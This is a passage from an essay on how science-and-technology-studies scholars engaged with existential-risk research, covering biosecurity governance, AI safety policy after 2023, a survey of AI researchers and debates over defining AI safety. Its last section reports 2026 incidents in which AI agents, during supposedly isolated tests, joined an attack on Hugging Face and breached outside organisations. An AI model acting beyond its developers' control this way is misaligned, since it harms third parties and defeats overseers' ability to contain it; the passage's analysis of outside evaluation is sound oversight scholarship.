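Sam Weiss Evans came to existential-risk research from STS without a permanent academic post. *Dr Sam Weiss Evans*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes his training as STS and places him at the Cambridge existential-risk centre in the 2018–19 academic year. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Sam Weiss Evans*, his Oxford doctorate examined how countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, revise their list of those goods.

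At Cambridge, Evans worked on a book about how people come to treat an area of science as a security concern. CRASSH's *Samuel Weiss Evans* gives one of the book's main points, that what a thing is, and whether it is a security concern, can't be separated from its context. A list of forbidden pathogens rests on roughly the opposite assumption, because an organism stays on the list regardless of who uses it or why.

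In *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, published in *Science*, Evans, Beal and colleagues (2020) applied this sort of thinking to policy. They noted that institutions keep trying new ways to prevent the misuse of biology but seldom evaluate or compare them. They wanted rule-makers to state and then test their assumptions about biology, security and society. Axios' *Coronavirus spawns a new model for biosecurity* (2020) explains the problem with existing policies, which focus on known dangerous pathogens while scientists are increasingly able to make new ones in the laboratory.

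Such experiments would have trouble measuring the outcome that matters most. Suppose a serious accident happens once in every 1,000 laboratory-years. If a regulator tried a new rule in 100 laboratories for five years, it would expect an average of only 0.5 accidents even if the rule changed nothing, so seeing none would be almost no evidence about whether the rule worked. The regulator could instead count near misses or unreported changes to experiments. STS scholars are good at finding such details in laboratories, but somebody would still have to show that fewer near misses mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

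The list of 18 authors on Evans and colleagues' paper is evidence of contact between the two fields. Evans gave affiliations with Harvard's STS programme, MIT and the Cambridge existential-risk centre. His co-authors included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre and Megan Palmer of Stanford.

Palmer trained as a biological engineer, so she too works on STS questions from outside the field. She is warier of scientists' self-governance than Sundaram is. In Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research*, she calls self-governance essential but warns that, unchecked, it could produce a "culture of invincibility". She also complains that governments rely on a narrow set of technical experts to assess risks, and Sundaram makes a similar point about the guest list at Asilomar.

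Evans does not seem to have lost standing in STS by working with existential-risk researchers. He later became a senior research fellow in Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, whose page *Sam Weiss Evans* lists him as co-leader, with Jasanoff, of a project on trust in science. He then left for policy work, first at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The Federation of American Scientists' page, also titled *Sam Weiss Evans*, gives his present job as senior adviser for biosecurity and global risk. According to the GES Colloquium's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*, he was due to explain in September 2026 how he had used STS principles to help design a proposed American biosecurity agency.

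### Chicago and elsewhere

At the University of Chicago, the sociologist of science James Evans has taught a course called "Are We Doomed?" with the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, who directs the university's Existential Risk Laboratory. James Evans belongs to the quantitative branch of his field and mainly uses computers to find patterns in very large collections of publications. His methods are closer to those of existential-risk research than an ethnographer's are. He is a useful example of a sociologist working with existential-risk researchers, but his case is less helpful for explaining why qualitative STS scholars did not.

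Clear cases from outside Britain and the United States are hard to find. The *Science* article had three co-authors who worked at the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, a government body. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who teaches at Stanford, spoke at the 2023 conference there about the permanent possibility of nuclear war. Filippa Lentzos, described on a Zencastr podcast as a social scientist specialising in biosecurity and biological arms control, has a position at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute but works mainly in London. None of these people is clearly an STS scholar who joined existential-risk research abroad.

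This may reflect where the institutes are. Sundaram and Mani found none in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk. In their search of Scopus, authors in Africa contributed to 1.1 per cent of publications and authors in South America to 3.4 per cent. An STS scholar in Nairobi or São Paulo who wanted to work on existential risk would have had few places to do it.

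### How the predictions fared

Only Edwards and Sam Weiss Evans combine a clear background in qualitative STS with a position at an existential-risk institute.

| Prediction | Paul Edwards | Sam Weiss Evans |
|---|---|---|
| University or public post | Yes, though his initiative took $2.38 million from Open Philanthropy | Yes, when he crossed over |
| Extinction or catastrophe without longtermism | Yes in his research, though he worked with effective altruists | Yes |
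| Governance and practice, no probabilities | Governance, with a forecast in words | Yes |
| Tenure | Yes, a full professor at Michigan | No, fellowships and research posts |

The prediction about money holds for both men, but it would probably have held anyway, because most STS scholars work at universities. Edwards's willingness to accept effective-altruist grants is more informative, because it shows that at least one senior STS scholar did not regard them as a reason to stay away. His case also fits a milder version of the explanation, in which a university post lets people accept such money without depending on it. Less than three years after receiving its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, the initiative invited Torres to speak.

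The explanation based on longtermism also fits these two cases reasonably well, since neither scholar's research depends on how many people might live in the far future. But Edwards shared an institute with students who cared a great deal about the long term, so an STS scholar could evidently work beside longtermists without adopting their ethics.

Both men also worked on governance, as the explanation based on forecasting predicts. But STS scholars study governance whatever the topic, so the two would probably have done so even if they had no objection to forecasts. Edwards is a better test because he said what he expected to happen. His example counts against the idea that STS training prevents people from judging how likely a disaster is, though it is consistent with a reluctance to put a number on that likelihood.

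The prediction about careers succeeds for Edwards and fails for Evans. Even two successes would have meant little. If half of all STS scholars had tenure and it made no difference to who crossed over, two crossers would both have tenure a quarter of the time:

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Five out of five would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, but fewer than five of the cases are clear. Senior people are also easier to find, because they direct programmes and have long public profiles.

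Both men had already studied dangerous technologies for years, and both were invited. Luby wrote to Edwards, and Cambridge gave Evans a fellowship. None of the four explanations predicts these similarities. Perhaps more STS scholars would have crossed over if somebody had asked them. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many others declined such invitations and the reasons they gave.

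## How AI policy brought the fields into contact after 2023

Before 2023, most STS scholars could ignore the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, because governments were not acting on it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many of the best-known scientists in AI signed it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence in a speech that September. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI and held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November. At about the same time, the British and American governments each announced an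 AI safety institute.

Experts disagreed about how dangerous AI was. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thought it was effectively zero. Governments had to decide whose judgement to trust, and STS scholars had studied decisions of that kind since Dorothy Nelkin's work in the 1970s. They could study this one without deciding who was right about extinction.

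### What governments meant by safety

US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on 1 November 2023 to coincide with the Bletchley summit. She said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. She also asked whether the threat is not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded Harris for raising current harms, but that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

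*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) uses the STS concept of a boundary object to explain how officials could agree about safety while meaning different things by it. A boundary object is something several groups can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in a 1989 study of a zoology museum, where amateur collectors and professional scientists cared about the same specimens for different reasons.

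Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote. The Blueprint mainly concerns harm from AI systems in ordinary use, including discrimination, whereas the bill was meant to prevent AI models from causing mass casualties or huge financial losses. The bill would not have covered a recruitment program that unfairly rejected women, though such a program would violate the Blueprint's standards, while a model that treated all its users equally could meet those standards and still help one of them build a weapon.

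This vagueness can help people cooperate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with civil rights, jobs and biosecurity under the same heading. But Wang thinks it can also hide a conflict. American officials could present limits on selling advanced chips to China as a safety measure, although the limits were mostly about competition, and worsening relations with China might themselves increase existential risk. Existential-risk researchers could use this argument, since many fear an arms race over AI.

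### Stilgoe and the critics

Jack Stilgoe, of University College London's STS department, had been in contact with existential-risk researchers well before the summit. In November 2017 he was a guest on a Future of Life Institute podcast (2017) about balancing the near-term and long-term risks of AI. His later work was more hostile. In March 2024 he presented *How real is the existential threat from AI?* (2024), a half-hour programme on BBC Radio 4. On the programme's web page, the BBC asked why people were throwing money and political influence at "a problem that isn't real", although this publicity may be blunter than Stilgoe himself.

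That July, Stilgoe spoke at the joint conference of the STS society and its European counterpart. In *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (2024), he argued that people were imagining AI's risks in ways that served the interests of a "technoscientific elite". He wrote that the new AI safety and alignment research communities' view of the technology and where it was heading was "already overdue for an STS demolition". He also planned to discuss his own part in these debates, as an advocate of responsible AI as well as an analyst of it.

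This is only the abstract of a talk, so it announces a refutation but doesn't include the argument. The target seems to be technological determinism, which STS scholars have good arguments against. But a technology can be dangerous without being inevitable, and the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause must have thought developers could choose to stop.

In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos applied to AI the approach that Pinch and Bijker had used to study bicycles. A sociologist using this approach asks which groups came to see AI as a threat to human existence and how they persuaded others. Such a study could explain why the idea was discussed at the Bletchley summit in 2023, but it would not show whether the idea is true.

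### A survey of AI researchers

Stilgoe and four colleagues then surveyed AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes what they think is the largest such survey so far. In its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

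In summer 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people whose names it had collected from AI papers posted on a preprint server since 2020. About 7.6 per cent started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3 per cent of the people invited. The team asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability of disaster. It read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some in two or three.

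Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety researchers' focus on long-term, speculative risks. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agreed that few researchers put extinction first, but thought that the language of existential risk had spread beyond a niche group and become a more mainstream way of thinking about AI.

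The low figure depends partly on the categories. Four others include answers from people who may have feared losing control of AI: "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0), unspecified "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). One answer in the last category, for example, predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans". Adding all five gives:

3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0

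This is an upper limit for these categories, because some answers may be counted in more than one and others had little to do with losing control. One of the "advanced AI" answers said only that AGI was the most interesting worry. Still, 12 per cent would be more than the share for malicious use alone. Combining categories also raises the share for worries about how people use AI, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use.

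Asking what people worry about most is also different from asking which danger they think governments should address first. Another survey, by the research group AI Impacts, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of the respondents said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat AI researchers as able to predict the future and hide their uncertainty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the existential-risk perspective.

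Dietterich's objection is reasonable, but the two results are compatible. Someone might think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and that misinformation is already getting worse. That person could easily name misinformation as the greatest worry and still want governments to spend heavily on preventing extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and AI researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Their survey does not support this advice, because it measured how worried people were, not how large the risks are. The researchers' worries also depended on their forecasts. About 5 per cent of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. A policymaker deciding which group has the better priorities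 therefore has to consider how likely AGI is.

The team also says the results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people close to a technology are less certain about it than people further away. The survey compared researchers with the British public but did not measure how certain either group was. More than three-quarters of the researchers worked at universities or research organisations, while companies were building the most advanced systems, so many of the researchers were also some distance from those systems. Karanam reports that similar shares of university and industry researchers worried about existential risk, so distance may have made little difference to this worry.

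### The arguments for the risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil came closer to assessing the danger itself. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find the assumptions behind them. According to *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary from Bareis's institute, Human-IST, they found a fragmented debate with many bold but unsubstantiated claims, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of tipping points. Anyone estimating the risk should want to know if a forecast of AI catastrophe depends on a bad growth model. But a study limited to peer-reviewed papers leaves out the many technical arguments that appear only on forums.

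In philosophy, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs and assesses sceptics' arguments, including one about checkpoints at which people could intervene. STS scholars have evidence about checkpoints like these. In Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, for example, NASA's formal reviews before each launch served this purpose and failed. A sociologist could help estimate the risk from AI by studying whether companies delay a product when a safety test goes badly.

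Few STS scholars have yet done this. Stilgoe, Galanos and the London survey team mainly study the people who warn of extinction, the influence of their ideas and whether other researchers agree with them. Bareis and colleagues examine the warnings as arguments but offer no estimate of their own.

It is harder to say how common this work has become. A count of conference sessions with "safety" or "existential risk" in their titles would miss Stilgoe's 2024 talk, which he gave in a panel on global sociotechnical imaginaries of AI. A count of STS scholars who wrote or advised on official assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, would instead measure how much governments want their help, since scholars need an invitation to contribute to these assessments, while anyone can submit a critical paper to a conference.

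### The pluralism statement

Some existential-risk researchers were already asking for help from other disciplines. In May 2023, about two weeks before the statement on extinction, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on pluralism in their field. In August, Futerman and 17 other researchers wrote in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023) that the field did not yet have the variety of methods and viewpoints it needed. They listed disciplines the field often neglected and put STS first, ahead of political science, anthropology and sociology.

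The signatories argued mainly from uncertainty. Evidence about existential risk is so sparse that researchers can reasonably start from different assumptions, and a field that pursues only one set will do badly if that set is wrong. They also thought that disagreement could lead to ideas nobody would have had alone, and that a broader group could build stronger political coalitions. They wanted the community to share the power to support different approaches, rather than leave it to a few funders. They accepted that this would cause more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

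Paul Edwards of Stanford was the only signatory who was clearly an STS scholar. Anders Sandberg and Florian Jehn signed, as did Thomas Meier, director of the Heidelberg centre that some effective altruists had found unhelpful. Stilgoe and his colleagues in London's STS department did not sign. The statement shows that some existential-risk researchers wanted STS scholars to join them, but it does not show that many STS scholars wanted to.

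When Futerman (2023) posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers disliked it. One called it "applause-lighting", meaning it praised something everybody likes without saying what should change, and wanted a list of which neglected approaches deserved more attention and which did not. Another suspected a plan to turn effective altruism into one more left-wing movement, and asked why, if differences were a strength, the authors did not want more Trump supporters or people who thought China should invade Taiwan.

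Futerman replied that the statement was about existential-risk research as a whole, not effective altruism. He agreed that deciding whom to exclude would be difficult, but thought a more varied community would be better at it. His critics were right that the statement gave no rule for telling a useful outsider from a useless one, the same difficulty Price had met with scientific mavericks.

When pressed for examples, Futerman suggested that researchers could study which organisations produce the most existential risk and how to reduce their power to do so. They could also borrow the idea of vulnerability from research on natural disasters, or use ethnography and actor-network theory from STS. Actor-network theory, which Latour helped to develop, treats people and objects as parts of the same network and follows the connections between them. A researcher using it to study an AI company might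 follow one safety test from the engineer who designed it, through the software and the report, to the manager who decided what the result meant.

Futerman also claimed that the field's members would have considered pausing AGI development much earlier if they had discussed AI alongside geoengineering. Nobody can test this directly, but it is plausible because geoengineering researchers had already called off the SPICE balloon test.

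In March 2024, researchers and collaborators at CSER, the Cambridge centre, signed a set of principles for their community, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published its own statement in favour of pluralism. The Oxford institute, which had helped to run the original workshop, closed that April.

### Sociotechnical safety

A third group of scholars tried to change what AI safety researchers study. Lazar and Nelson (2023) made their case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University. Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had been acting director of the White House's science office and had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that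 worked on harm from existing products. They argued that a technical approach was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical one could limit "current and potential dangers of advanced AI".

In their article, Lazar and Nelson accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous and argued about how to make it safe, whereas Stilgoe's talk treated it as a distraction from real problems. If engineers train a model to refuse to help with weapons, for example, the public's safety also depends on who can remove that training, whether rivals sell a model without it, and whether managers will delay a release if the training fails. A purely technical test of the model would not cover these factors.

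In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI systems at three levels, covering what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider society. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why the distinction matters, since a model might answer written questions about virology very well without clearly helping novices in a laboratory. Developers who test only the model could therefore overestimate the immediate danger. They could also underestimate other dangers, such as the failure of a system that many people rely on.

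Researchers from both sides found common ground. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* reports that people concerned about different AI risks have considerable overlap in what they want, and suggests research that starts from this overlap. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, participants at a workshop that Lazar helped to organise said that AI safety researchers had largely left out community advocacy groups.

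Some people opposed a broader definition. Mike Solana, a vice-president of the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that there was an obvious difference between protecting civilisation and checking how many women in headscarves appeared in generated pictures of mechanics. He thought people preoccupied with diversity benefited from the confusion. His example is a caricature, but it points to a more serious worry that if one word covers both problems, a company could do well on the easier one and say its AI is safe.

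Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most careful defence of the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?* They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or human extinction. They compare this with a definition limited to catastrophes from future systems and one that treats AI safety as a kind of engineering.

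They judge the three definitions by whether each explains what existing safety research has in common, and by whether using it would reduce harm. They think the catastrophic definition fails to explain existing research, because most technical work in the field uses present-day models and also applies to ordinary harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained both. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. They argue that using either of these narrow definitions would also hinder efforts to reduce harm, because some useful projects would get low priority before anyone had considered their merits. They therefore want the two groups of researchers to share conferences and journals, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

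One objection is that work on catastrophes would lose money and attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not. Ranking projects this way requires the kind of estimate that many STS scholars avoid making. For example, a project certain to save 1,000 lives through more reliable medical software should rank below one that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 expected lives, but above one that cuts it by one in 100 million, which is worth 80.

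Even this broad definition leaves out much of what STS scholars do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety researchers usually assume that an outcome is harmful and measurable, and that work questioning these assumptions often falls outside AI safety. Questions about power and legitimacy mostly fall outside it too, so a sociologist who asked who gave a company the right to build AGI would still be in another field. Lazar, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are philosophers, so here, as at Cambridge, an idea from STS had entered the study of catastrophic risk mostly through people from other disciplines.

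### The incidents of 2026

METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that covers the use of an external auditor, the Associated Press reported.

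All the STS research described above predates these events, and the survey's answers date from 2024. The incidents make it harder to describe AI systems acting outside their developers' control as merely a speculative risk, which weakens the advice that O'Donovan and colleagues gave policymakers in March. The incidents do not show that AI is likely to cause extinction.

The new schemes raise questions that STS scholars have studied for decades. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company will learn things that no document records, such as which warnings the engineers usually ignore. But the evaluator may start to ignore them too, as NASA's managers did. Someone who visits twice a year would be less likely to pick up these habits but would see less. The companies could use both kinds of evaluator, and a sociologist could compare what each noticed. The sociologist would also need to know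 who chose the evaluators, who could dismiss them and whether they could publish what they found.
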